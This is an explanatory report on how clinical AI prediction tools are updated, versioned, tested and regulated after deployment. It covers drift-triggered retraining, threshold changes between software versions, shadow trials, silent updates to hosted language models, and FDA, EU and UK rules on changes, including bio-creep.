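Updating after **a measured decline** in performance ties the update to the problem it is meant to fix. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the trigger was an average gap of more than 3 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. For one of the COVID-19 models, a 28-day survival score, every updating method the researchers tried left the gap about 10 points smaller than not updating. AUROC was similar across methods, and updating only the intercept worked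 almost as well as full recalibration. The Vanderbilt group's six years of monitoring a kidney injury model also support this trigger.

This trigger comes late when labels are slow or cases are few, and a tool's own success can set it off by mistake.

A detected shift in a model's inputs or predictions can start an update before the outcome labels arrive. Like all monitoring without labels, this trigger can miss concept drift and raise false alarms. Even after a correct early alarm, staff may have to wait to respond, because recalibration and retraining both need outcomes from after the shift.

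**A known outside event**, such as a new guideline, coding system or scanner, gives the hospital a chance to prepare. Rotalinti and colleagues expect a sudden, large drift caused by a new guideline or policy to lead to a model update, whatever its root cause. If a guideline redefines sepsis and old records contain the necessary measurements, staff can relabel past patients under the new definition and have a retrained model ready on the day the guideline takes effect. They can't prepare a model this way for a new treatment or disease.

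The evidence for this trigger is mostly individual cases, such as the mammography software update described earlier. The trigger may flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones that were not announced. The largest study of drift-triggered updating included both kinds of change.

### Drift-triggered updating in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model was a neural network designed for sequences. Every 24 hours, it used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020, but it was never used to guide care.

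The drift detector used a model trained on the reference patients to predict risks for both the reference group and a newer group, then applied a statistical test to check whether the two sets of risks had the same distribution. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination of model and test after trying several on artificial shifts. Because the detector compares predictions, it does not detect changes in the inputs that leave the predictions unchanged.

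In a first test on known differences between groups of patients, the detector picked up differences by age and by whether patients came from a nursing home or another acute hospital, but none by sex. It also detected a shift when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, but not in the opposite direction. This move lowered AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, which a dashboard showing AUROC alone would have presented as an improvement. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity, fell by 0.26.

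Surprisingly, the detector found no shift in February 2015, when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage, to a more sensitive version, although a cautious hospital would have planned to check its model then. The detector did find shifts at another hospital when the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. One change happened in 2015 and the other in 2018, but the paper is inconsistent about which came first. AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after these changes, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. Some of these groups were small, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

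A long comparison period can dilute a brief shift so much that it goes undetected. The researchers found no shift when they treated the COVID-19 pandemic as one period, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Subasri and colleagues simulated updating from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates that followed a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best settings were 120 days between updates, training on the previous 60 days of data, comparing 1,000 hospital stays at a time and a P value threshold of 0.01. Training for longer caused overfitting and made the model lose what it had learned before. Using all patients worked better than using only those the model had classified correctly or as positive.

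The study's main result is that drift-triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic (P = 0.007), but that figure is probably an error. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than random. Yet the same kind of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups that the paper describes, on test data that include the first months of the pandemic. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

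Some of the triggered version's advantage over fixed schedules may come from updating less often, since the scheduled updates ran every 7 to 60 days. Updating every 120 days regardless of drift would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers also chose their settings by trying many combinations, and they warn that other hospitals would need to find their own.

In the study, training on data from all seven hospitals improved AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community sites. But fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community data steadily worsened the model's performance at academic hospitals. A maker that updates one shared model with data from its newest customers could therefore worsen its performance for existing ones.

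### Models that keep learning

A model can be updated as often as after each new patient, and *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* includes this in its definition of dynamic updating. Supporters of continuous learning argue that patients and practice change all the time, so a locked model is out of date from its first day. Critics reply that an error can spread through the model before anyone notices, in addition to the objections about labels and auditing that Dolin and colleagues raised. Feedback from the tool's own effects makes this worse, because the model learns from altered outcomes that nobody has reviewed.

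Much of this dispute depends on how many parameters can change. A model that adjusts only its intercept and slope can drift, but staff can plot both values and reset them. If a neural network adjusts thousands of weights, staff can't track the changes this way.

In 2022, Feng and other researchers proposed online recalibration, a cautious form of continuous learning. Their method treats the intercept and slope as uncertain, starts from the assumption that the original model is right, and moves away from it only as far as new outcomes justify. They proved a limit on how much worse its predictions can be, on average, than the locked model's. The method outperformed the locked model in simulations and on real patient records.

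A simplified version of the sepsis example, in which only the intercept can change, shows how the caution works. Suppose both hospitals initially expect a correction of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a month of data then gives an estimate of −0.72. The large hospital's estimate has a standard error of about 0.22, so the method moves the intercept to −0.47. At the hospital a tenth the size, the standard error is about 0.68, so the intercept moves only to −0.12. The small hospital corrects real drift more slowly, but one unusual month does it little harm. The guarantee covers the average over all patients, so it does not rule out a bad month or harm to a small group.

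Continuous or frequent retraining carries larger risks. Guan and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns from new data gets worse at what it used to do well. The risk is especially high for rare diseases and small groups of patients. If the invented hospital retrains on the latest 60 days, the data will include about 100 sepsis cases. If a rare infection causes 2% of them, the model will have only two examples to learn from and may lose the pattern, even though the next patient with that infection will look just like the earlier ones. Mixing old cases into the new data or freezing part of the model reduces this risk. In the transplant study, adding seven older quarters of data raised the retrained model's calibration slope from 0.02 to 0.76. But older data also preserve the associations that the update is supposed to replace.

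An update can also improve average performance while widening gaps between groups, as in the VA surgery study. When Subasri and colleagues added diagnosis codes to their model, overall performance rose, but it also differed more between diagnostic groups. They took this into account when choosing the model's inputs.

### Choices that research has not settled

Experts have not agreed on whether to update a model when its inputs have shifted but its accuracy has held. Davis and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an update may be unnecessary until accuracy falls enough to matter clinically. If a new patient mix has only pushed more patients over the alert threshold, the hospital may need more nurses rather than a new model. The argument for updating early is that a hospital can't be sure accuracy has held when outcomes are few or take a long time to appear. A sensible compromise is for clinicians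 to review recent cases when inputs shift, while the hospital prepares an updated model without releasing it. None of the studies above compared this approach with updating immediately.

It is also unclear whether to accept an improvement too small to matter to patients. The developers of two models that predict side effects of the antibiotic tigecycline retrained both on more patients. According to *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients*, neither new version differed significantly from the old one (p = 0.243 and p = 0.757), and the developers adopted both. Adopting them is defensible, since the new versions were trained on more data and the tests included only 380 and 114 patients. But every new version needs checking, and clinicians have to get used to it.

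The value of a small gain depends on how many patients it reaches. Raising the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 70% to 71% with no extra false alarms would find one more case every two months at the hypothetical hospital, which may not justify the work. Across a health system with 50,000 cases a year, the same update would find 500 more each year. The published tests for choosing an update assess only statistical significance. Davis and colleagues proposed giving more weight to accuracy near the risk levels at which clinicians change treatment, but this requires agreement on what those levels are.

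The hardest case is a model that no update can restore. The existing tests pick the best available update without checking whether it is good enough, and recalibration can make a failed model appear to work. Suppose the sepsis model loses all ability to rank patients. Recalibration would set the slope to zero and give everyone a risk of 5%. The O:E ratio would be a perfect 1, but the alerts would stop because no patient would reach the 10% threshold. Retraining helps only if the inputs still contain the information the model needs. If they don't, the hospital has to find new inputs, limit the tool to patients for whom it still works, or stop using it. Davis and colleagues listed this among the decisions for which hospitals had no guidance.

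## Version control for clinical AI

A clinical AI tool becomes a new version when its model is updated, or when the model stays the same but the alert threshold or laboratory feed changes. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, data interfaces, thresholds and supporting software among the things that can alter what the user sees. For a generative tool, the version also includes the prompt (its standing instructions) and the underlying language model, which often belongs to another company. The workflow is also part of the version, because an error does less harm when a doctor checks every result.

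| Part of the version | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The maker retrains the model | Patients change places in the ranking |
| Preprocessing | New code fills in missing results differently | Risks change for patients with few tests |
| Input mapping | The laboratory renames a test | The model treats the result as missing |
| Alert threshold | Staff raise it from 10% to 15% | Fewer alerts and more missed cases |
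| Prompt | Staff ask for shorter notes | The tool leaves out some symptoms |
| Third-party model | The supplier replaces it | New kinds of error appear |
| Workflow | The hospital drops a second reader | More of the tool's errors reach patients |

A product can keep its name through all of these changes, as Epic's sepsis model did when its design changed completely. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 was a regression with fixed coefficients, while version 2, released in November 2022, is a set of decision trees trained on local data. Two hospitals that run version 2 may therefore have different models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems, though differences between their patients may explain some of that range.

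A scanner software update, like the mammography one described earlier, can affect models differently. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested unchanged breast cancer models on ultrasound data from old and new versions of the scanner's software. Two models did better with the new software and one did worse.

### Old thresholds on new versions

CAD4TB scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis, and clinics send people above a chosen score for a sputum test. *CAD4TB software updates* compared three versions in 9,912 people.

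| Version | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 40 | Specificity at 40 | Threshold that best matches a radiologist's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 40 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 20 |

Versions 6 and 7 have nearly the same AUROC, but a clinic that switched from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would miss 33 of every 100 cases instead of 11.

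*Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) reports that an update to Lunit's tuberculosis software raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so a clinic that kept it would send 769 of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis for more tests, up from 542. The original comparison, *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, found that the new version had a better AUROC, with the gains concentrated among older men who had previously had tuberculosis. But when the researchers reset the threshold to give 90% sensitivity, specificity was not significantly better than with the old version.

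### A controlled release

*Beyond overall accuracy* recommends managing an update as a change to a clinical intervention, with a locked version, shadow testing, recalibration and a rollback plan. None of this works unless the hospital stores a version identifier with every prediction. Suppose a hospital moves half its wards to a new version and overall sensitivity falls from 70% to 65%. Sensitivity may have fallen to 60% on the updated wards and stayed at 70% elsewhere, or it may have fallen everywhere for another reason. Staff can tell which happened only if they know which version made each prediction.

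The hospital also needs a record of each change that gives its date, the reason for it, who approved it, and the data and supporting software behind the new version. Makers may consider some changes too small to test. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, the researchers retested the tool after changes to the model's architecture but considered retesting redundant after corrections to the code. Skipping those retests is risky because a correction to preprocessing code can change every score. Running a fixed set of saved images through the tool before and after each correction would be an easy check.

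Before release, the hospital can run the new version in shadow mode, hidden from clinicians, to catch problems. In *The silent trial* (2022), a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had an AUROC of 0.90 in development but 0.50 in shadow mode. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was blocked and the image format. After they corrected for these, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that used shadow mode to choose a tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

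Hospitals run silent trials inconsistently. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review led by Lana Tikhomirov, which found that researchers varied widely in how they ran the trials and what they measured. Some used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Terminology varies too. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence in context* that "silent trial", "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" all mean the same thing. There are no formal guidelines, but McCradden, who also worked on the Tikhomirov review, leads a project to write guidance and wants silent trials to become mandatory.

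Shadow mode doesn't capture clinicians' reactions to the new version's output, as Yousef and colleagues note. It can also favour the new version, because clinicians act only on the old version's alerts and may prevent some of the cases it flags. Suppose each version of the sepsis alert would flag 35 of 50 cases, 30 of them the same. Treatment prevents 14 of the cases that the old version flags, including 12 that both versions flag, so only 36 cases are recorded. The old version flagged 21 of these and the new version flagged 23, including all 5 that it alone flagged, because nobody treated those early. The measured sensitivity is therefore 58% for the old version and 64% for the new one, although both would be 70% without treatment.

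### Comparing versions on the same patients

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on two versions of DERM at two NHS trusts. DERM analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions and recommends discharge or referral to a dermatologist. Version A ran from July 2021 to April 2022, followed by version B until October 2022.

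| | Birmingham, A | Birmingham, B | West Suffolk, A | West Suffolk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for skin cancer | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sensitivity for all lesions needing referral | 93.4% | 87.4% | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Specificity for lesions needing referral | 49.4% | 73.4% | 40.7% | 70.1% |
| Share of lesions that were cancer | 16% | 7% | 21% | 11% |

Version B referred every cancer and far fewer harmless lesions than version A. But in Birmingham it labelled as benign 97 of the 770 lesions that needed referral. None of the 97 was a cancer, but they were conditions such as actinic keratosis, which can precede one. Among such lesions, the share labelled benign rose from at most 11% with version A to 16% with version B. The paper's abstract gives the sensitivity for cancer and the improved specificity but does not mention this increase.

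The two versions read different mixes of lesions, which is a reason for caution about all of these differences. Cancer was about half as common among version B's lesions (last row of the table), perhaps partly because the study left out lesions still awaiting a diagnosis. Some of version B's apparent improvement may therefore come from easier cases. Another reason for caution is that several of the researchers work for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM.

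Running both versions on the same saved photographs would have removed the difference in patients. *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography* did this with thyroid scans and found that the updated version agreed more closely with the human assessor. However, the maker had trained the update partly on data from the same site, so the test may have included scans used in that training. A hospital should keep some test cases that it never sends to the maker.

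Testing both versions on the same patients also requires far fewer cases. To detect a rise in sensitivity from 70% to 75% (with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm risk) using separate groups, the hospital would need about 980 septic patients for each version. If both versions read the same patients, and 8% of septic patients are caught only by the new version and 3% only by the old one, about 270 are enough, because the cases on which the versions agree don't add noise to the comparison. If the hospital has stored the original inputs, it can use past patients and finish the comparison in days.

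### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new version starts on a few wards or with extra checks. Thomas and colleagues recommend that a specialist review the tool's decisions at first, and suggest continuing until the tool has met its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites. In their study, a dermatologist reviewed every case that DERM had marked for discharge. These reviews caught 12 skin cancers under version A and none under version B.

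A small first stage of a rollout can reveal a broken data feed but not a moderate loss of accuracy. If the invented hospital starts on wards with a tenth of its patients, confirming a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 60% would again take 27 months, so the comparison on past patients has to come first.

To roll back, the hospital must restore the whole earlier version, including its threshold. Suppose a clinic running CAD4TB version 7 at a threshold of 20 returns to version 6 but leaves the threshold at 20. Version 6's specificity is only 33% at a threshold of 40 and would be lower still at 20, so the clinic would send most people without TB for a sputum test.

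### When a better model makes the team worse

Clinicians learn where a tool is reliable and check less carefully there. Suppose the sepsis alert finds 17 of 20 cases on surgical wards and 18 of 30 on medical wards. Surgical nurses trust it and rarely look further, while medical nurses check for themselves and find 8 of the 12 cases it misses. Together, the alert and the nurses miss 3 surgical and 4 medical cases, or 7 in all.

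A new version finds 13 surgical and 24 medical cases, which raises sensitivity from 70% to 74%. But until the nurses change their habits, they and the alert will together miss 9 cases (7 surgical and 2 medical), and two more patients a month will go without early treatment than before.

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, proposed a way to measure this risk before release. Like AUROC, their measure uses pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without:

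compatibility = pairs both versions rank correctly / pairs the old version ranks correctly

Their example has 11 patients who form 30 such pairs.

| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version right | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| New version wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 4 | 30 |

AUROC rises from 0.87 (26/30) to 0.93 (28/30), and compatibility is 0.96 (25/26). Compatibility is high partly because the new version makes only two errors, so it could not have been below 0.92 (24/26). A hospital should compare the result with this minimum rather than with zero.

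Ötles and colleagues also trained models to preserve the old version's correct rankings, using intensive care records to predict deaths in hospital. Ordinary updates reversed 5.3% of the pairs of patients that the old model had ranked correctly, while updates trained to preserve those rankings reversed 3.4%. The latter had an AUROC 0.009 lower on average. This difference may be due to chance, but the margin of error includes a loss of 0.03.

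No clinicians took part, so we don't know whether higher compatibility helps them or how high it needs to be. Ötles and colleagues suggest that, for alerts, counting patients may be better than counting pairs, since staff see only whether an alert fires. Both measures are averages, so they can hide a group of new errors on one ward. I would also have staff list the patients whom only the new version gets wrong and look for what those patients have in common.

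Language models pose the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an updated model could be more accurate on average and still fail on questions the old version had answered correctly. The new model's confidence helped predict these failures on some tasks but not on others. The tests were not clinical, but the results are a reason not to rely on a model's confidence to find errors introduced by an update.

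### Updates the hospital does not control

A supplier can change a hosted language model without telling the hospital. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026) warns that local teams often cannot reliably detect such changes. Users may notice them first. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), physicians described upgrades after which their draft notes used more formal language and repeated fewer diagnoses. They welcomed these changes, but a missing symptom would be harder to notice than a change of tone.

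Several studies have put the same clinical questions to a chatbot months apart:

- *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (2026) covers 12 scenarios, tested in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some answers moved closer to guidelines and others further away.
- *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (2025) found that correct yes-or-no answers rose from 47 to 50 out of 51 over 180 days, while multiple-choice performance fell below its starting level.
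- *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* (2025) scored cancer treatment advice from a model called GPT-4o in August 2024 and again in August 2025. The mean score rose from 0.5 to 0.88, but only four cases were involved.

These studies are small, and some of the changes may be random variation. They are good evidence that a test result can go out of date, but weak evidence of how much of the change was due to updates.

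A model's name is not enough to identify it. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that "GPT-4" covered several releases, and that accuracy on one test of prime numbers fell from 84% with the March 2023 release to 51% with the June release. Under the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline, researchers should report the model's name, version and snapshot date. Hospitals could store the same details with every draft note.

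A dated snapshot may not be completely stable either. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect that appeared in all eight runs of an experiment in May 2026 but in none of eight runs in June, although both sets used the same dated GPT-4o snapshot. The researchers concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. However, this is one non-clinical case, and a change in the software around the model could have produced the same result.

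The remedy is to test the model regularly on fixed cases, as laboratories test their machines with control samples. Suppose a hospital runs the same 100 old transcripts through its note writer every week, and about 5% of the notes normally change in some important way between runs. Twelve or more changes in a week would happen by chance about once in four or five years, so a result that high would justify calling the supplier. The hospital has to run these tests through the same interface that clinicians use. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) notes that an update which made GPT-4o excessively agreeable affected the chat product but not the developer interface.

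Suppliers also withdraw models. A company that runs a commercial question-answering system reports in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) that it has had to move to a new model roughly every 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications and found that four in five moves away from a retired model happened after it had stopped working. These late moves were more common when suppliers gave less notice. A hospital that moves late cannot compare the old and new models on new cases or roll back to the old one. Its contract should require notice of changes and a period in which both models are available. The FDA has also raised questions about devices built on other companies' models.

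Hosting an open model lets a hospital decide when to change it, but the hospital must then maintain the model itself. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (2026) found that newer open models scored higher on average, but scores varied widely among models released in the same period. It recommends freezing the version and retesting before any upgrade.

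### Telling users what changed

In 2016 the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator slightly overestimated risk for the patients at lowest and highest risk and underestimated it for those in between. According to Infection Control Today's *ACS NSQIP surgical risk calculator has good prediction accuracy study finds*, the college planned a recalibration that would be "invisible to the user". A surgeon who had learned to adjust for the old error would then have kept adjusting after it was fixed.

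By 2022 the calculator had an update banner that, according to Davis and colleagues, prepared users for noticeable changes in predictions and invited them to report concerns. In August 2026 the American College of Surgeons (ACS) front page for the calculator listed version 4.0.4 and a last parameter update in April 2026, but did not describe what had changed. Surgeons can tell from the date that a patient's estimated risk may differ from an earlier estimate, but not whether it will be higher or lower.

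The college's terms also forbid hospitals from building the calculator into their record systems or automating it. A hospital therefore cannot automatically store the version with each prediction or run its past patients' data through an updated version. A surgeon who records a predicted risk before an operation would have to write down the version by hand.

Davis and colleagues suggest matching the message to the size of the change and to how much users know about AI. A new threshold may need only one sentence, such as "scores now run lower, and the referral threshold has moved from 47 to 20". In the sepsis example, the hospital would need to speak to the surgical nurses before the release and tell them that the new version misses 7 of their 20 monthly cases, up from 3.

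## How much new evidence a changed tool needs

A new version of a clinical AI tool may need a regulator's review, new tests by its maker and new tests by each hospital that uses it. Any of these can be necessary without the others. For example, the mammography software update described earlier did not change the AI, so the AI's maker had no new version to submit for review. But clinics that installed the update still needed to retest the AI.

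The table gives typical answers for the invented sepsis alert, assuming that it is a device the FDA regulates.

| Change | New FDA review? | New tests by the maker? | New tests by the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrected on the alert screen | No | A quick check | No |
| Model retrained within an authorised plan | No | Yes, as the plan specifies | Yes |
| Model retrained without a plan | Probably | Yes | Yes |
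| Alert extended to children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital switches to a new laboratory feed | No | No | Yes |

Many tools never go through FDA review, including most models that hospitals build for their own use. For those tools, tests by the maker and the hospital are the only check on a new version.

### The US rule and change plans

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The American Hospital Association puts the share at more than 96%, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. After clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The maker initially decides whether a change requires a new 510(k). If it decides not to submit one, it records its reasons in its own files.

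The rule works badly for a model that needs frequent retraining, because each review can take months. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review a series of changes before the maker has made them. The plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and the way the maker will release the update.
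3. The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, and weighs the benefits and risks of the changes separately and together.

If a listed change passes its tests, the maker can release it without a new application. A 2019 FDA paper gives the example of software that monitors intensive care patients for signs of instability. A plan could cover retraining that reduces false alarms without losing sensitivity. But if the retrained model could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker would need a new review before claiming this, because the plan did not include it.

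The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA finalised its guidance on the plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The statute allows a maker to add a plan to a device already on sale through a later application, although Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises makers that a plan must be part of the initial authorisation.

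Most devices still have no plan. A review of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 found that about a sixth had one. That figure doesn't measure how many makers have used their plans to release an update.

### The EU and UK rules

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check a product must pass before sale) after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This allowance resembles a PCCP, but the Act has no separate procedure for authorising the plan. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk tool takes on the maker's legal duties, so a hospital that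 retrains a purchased model could become responsible for having it assessed.

None of this applies to most clinical tools yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act lists individually, which include triage of emergency patients, and the second is for AI in products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the group to which these duties apply directly. For now, makers follow the EU's medical device rules, under which an independent assessor may have to approve a significant change.

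The postponed duties could also discourage updates. A tool already on sale when the duties take effect will be subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, so a maker could avoid them by not updating an ageing model.

In Great Britain, makers must get significant changes approved if an outside body assessed the original device. But the rules put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products and no outside body reviews the first version or any later one. In 2023, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, and its American and Canadian counterparts agreed five non-binding principles for change plans. Under these principles, plans should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users and designed for the product's whole life. The MHRA also has a project on AI that changes after release, named after the ship of Theseus.

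All of these rules apply when somebody changes the tool. The definitions don't require a new review if a static model loses accuracy because patients have changed. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) identifies the same gap in US quality rules, which require new testing after release for a design change but not for drift.

### When small losses add up

If the maker of the sepsis alert may release any version whose sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below that of the previous version, five updates can lower sensitivity from 70% to 60%. Each update follows the rule, but together they cause the hospital to miss five more septic patients a month.

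Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, call this bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with, until the latest is hardly better than a placebo.

Creep is more likely if the maker passes an update whenever a test finds no significant difference. Suppose the maker compares each new version with the last on 200 septic patients, and the two versions disagree about 11% of them. An update that loses 2 percentage points of sensitivity will pass about 79% of the time, and five such updates in a row have roughly a 30% chance of all passing.

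A stricter rule makes the maker prove that the loss is smaller than 2 points. If the two versions are equally good, the maker needs about 1,700 septic patients for an 80% chance of passing. A maker with many customers can collect that many cases, but the invented hospital would need almost three years. With that many patients, an update that loses 1 point will still pass about a third of the time.

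Changing the version used for comparison gives more protection. The table shows how far sensitivity could fall from 70% after five updates under different rules, if the tests measured it perfectly.

| Rule for accepting an update | Lowest possible sensitivity | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 points below the previous version | 60% | Losses add up |
| At most 2 points below the original | 68% | Later versions can lose earlier gains |
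| At most 2 points below the best version so far | 68% | A lucky test result can set the bar too high |
| Better than the previous version | 70% | Blocks neutral updates, such as security fixes |

A maker could require each update to stay within 2 points of both the original and the current version. This would keep performance from declining gradually over many updates, and would also keep a version with 80% sensitivity from being replaced by one with 68%.

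The comparison has to use the same current patients for every version. If the population has changed so that the original would now find only 64% of cases, a new version that finds 66% is an improvement, but it would fail if judged against the original's old score of 70%. The maker therefore has to keep the original working, which may be impossible if it relies on a language model that the supplier has withdrawn.

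Comparing a tool with its original version also makes a decline much easier for a hospital to detect. The hospital can barely detect each 2-point loss in its own data, but if the first and last versions disagree about a fifth of septic patients, it needs only about 120 cases, less than three months' worth, to detect a total loss of 10 points.

In simulations, Feng, Emerson and Simon found that bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules that did not control the error rate across updates. They designed two rules that do control it. One limits the expected number of bad updates approved over time, and the other limits their share of all approvals. Both rules prevented most bad approvals and still let through most useful updates. However, the guarantees assume that the patients and the data source stay constant, and makers often update a model because one of these has changed.

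The rules also need unbiased test results. Suppose a maker trains 20 equally good candidates and tests them all on the same 500 septic patients. If any two candidates disagree on 11% of the patients, the highest-scoring one will look about 2 percentage points better than it is, which is enough to hide a 2-point loss. Testing the chosen candidate on new cases would remove this advantage.

US law prevents one form of bio-creep. When another maker seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one, it can use only the version that the FDA reviewed, not versions released later under a PCCP. The FDA's guidance also asks makers to consider the combined effect of all planned changes. Makers can only predict that effect, so whether losses in performance can accumulate across actual updates still depends on the tests and pass marks in each plan.

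### The FDA's paper on generative devices

In August 2026, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked how to assess devices that produce text or other open-ended output. It is a discussion paper that makes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything it describes. Covington expects formal guidance to be months or years away, because key guidance came years after the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices.

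The FDA has little experience authorising generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of them generative. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, counts one exception, a tool from UpDoc cleared in December 2025. But Innolitics describes the tool as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be over what counts as generative.

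Under the paper's approach, a maker would first run benchmark tests on the finished device to check, for example, whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its intended use and calculates doses correctly. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, which could involve past patients' data, shadow mode, actors playing patients or a clinical trial. Testing only the foundation model (the general-purpose model inside the device) would not be enough, because the instructions and safeguards around it also affect the output.

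These results would be the baseline for three kinds of monitoring:

- **Re-benchmarking** repeats the tests periodically, against pass marks set before release.
- **Clinician review** has independent clinicians check a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- **Drift monitoring** looks for a decline caused by changes in the patients, the data or parts of the device.

Re-benchmarking works well for catching changes made by a supplier, and its fixed pass marks protect against bio-creep. Innolitics has proposed doing it every night. But re-benchmarking can't detect a change in the patients, because the test cases stay the same. Scores may also rise without real improvement if public test questions end up in the foundation model's training data, a problem the FDA acknowledges. Clinician review covers real patients but is slow and expensive, and the FDA asks whether AI supervisors could do some of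 the monitoring.

The FDA has not decided which changes would need its approval. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from recording the change in the maker's quality system to getting FDA authorisation before release, with PCCPs as one way to handle expected changes. Updates from a supplier are the hardest to handle because the maker cannot easily plan for them. The agency asks how makers should detect these updates and evaluate their effects.

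Part of its answer is a master file, in which the developer of a foundation model would confidentially give the FDA information that device makers could cite in their applications. It could include the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and a commitment to give notice of updates. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to the files that makers of gel capsules use to keep their ingredients secret from the drug companies they supply. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

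The commitment to give notice is probably the most valuable part for monitoring, because a device maker that knows the date of an update can test the device beforehand. But master files would be voluntary, and the FDA doubts that developers have much incentive to disclose this information. Large device makers might get the same promise in a contract, but small ones have less bargaining power and would benefit more from a file the developer had already prepared.

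### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

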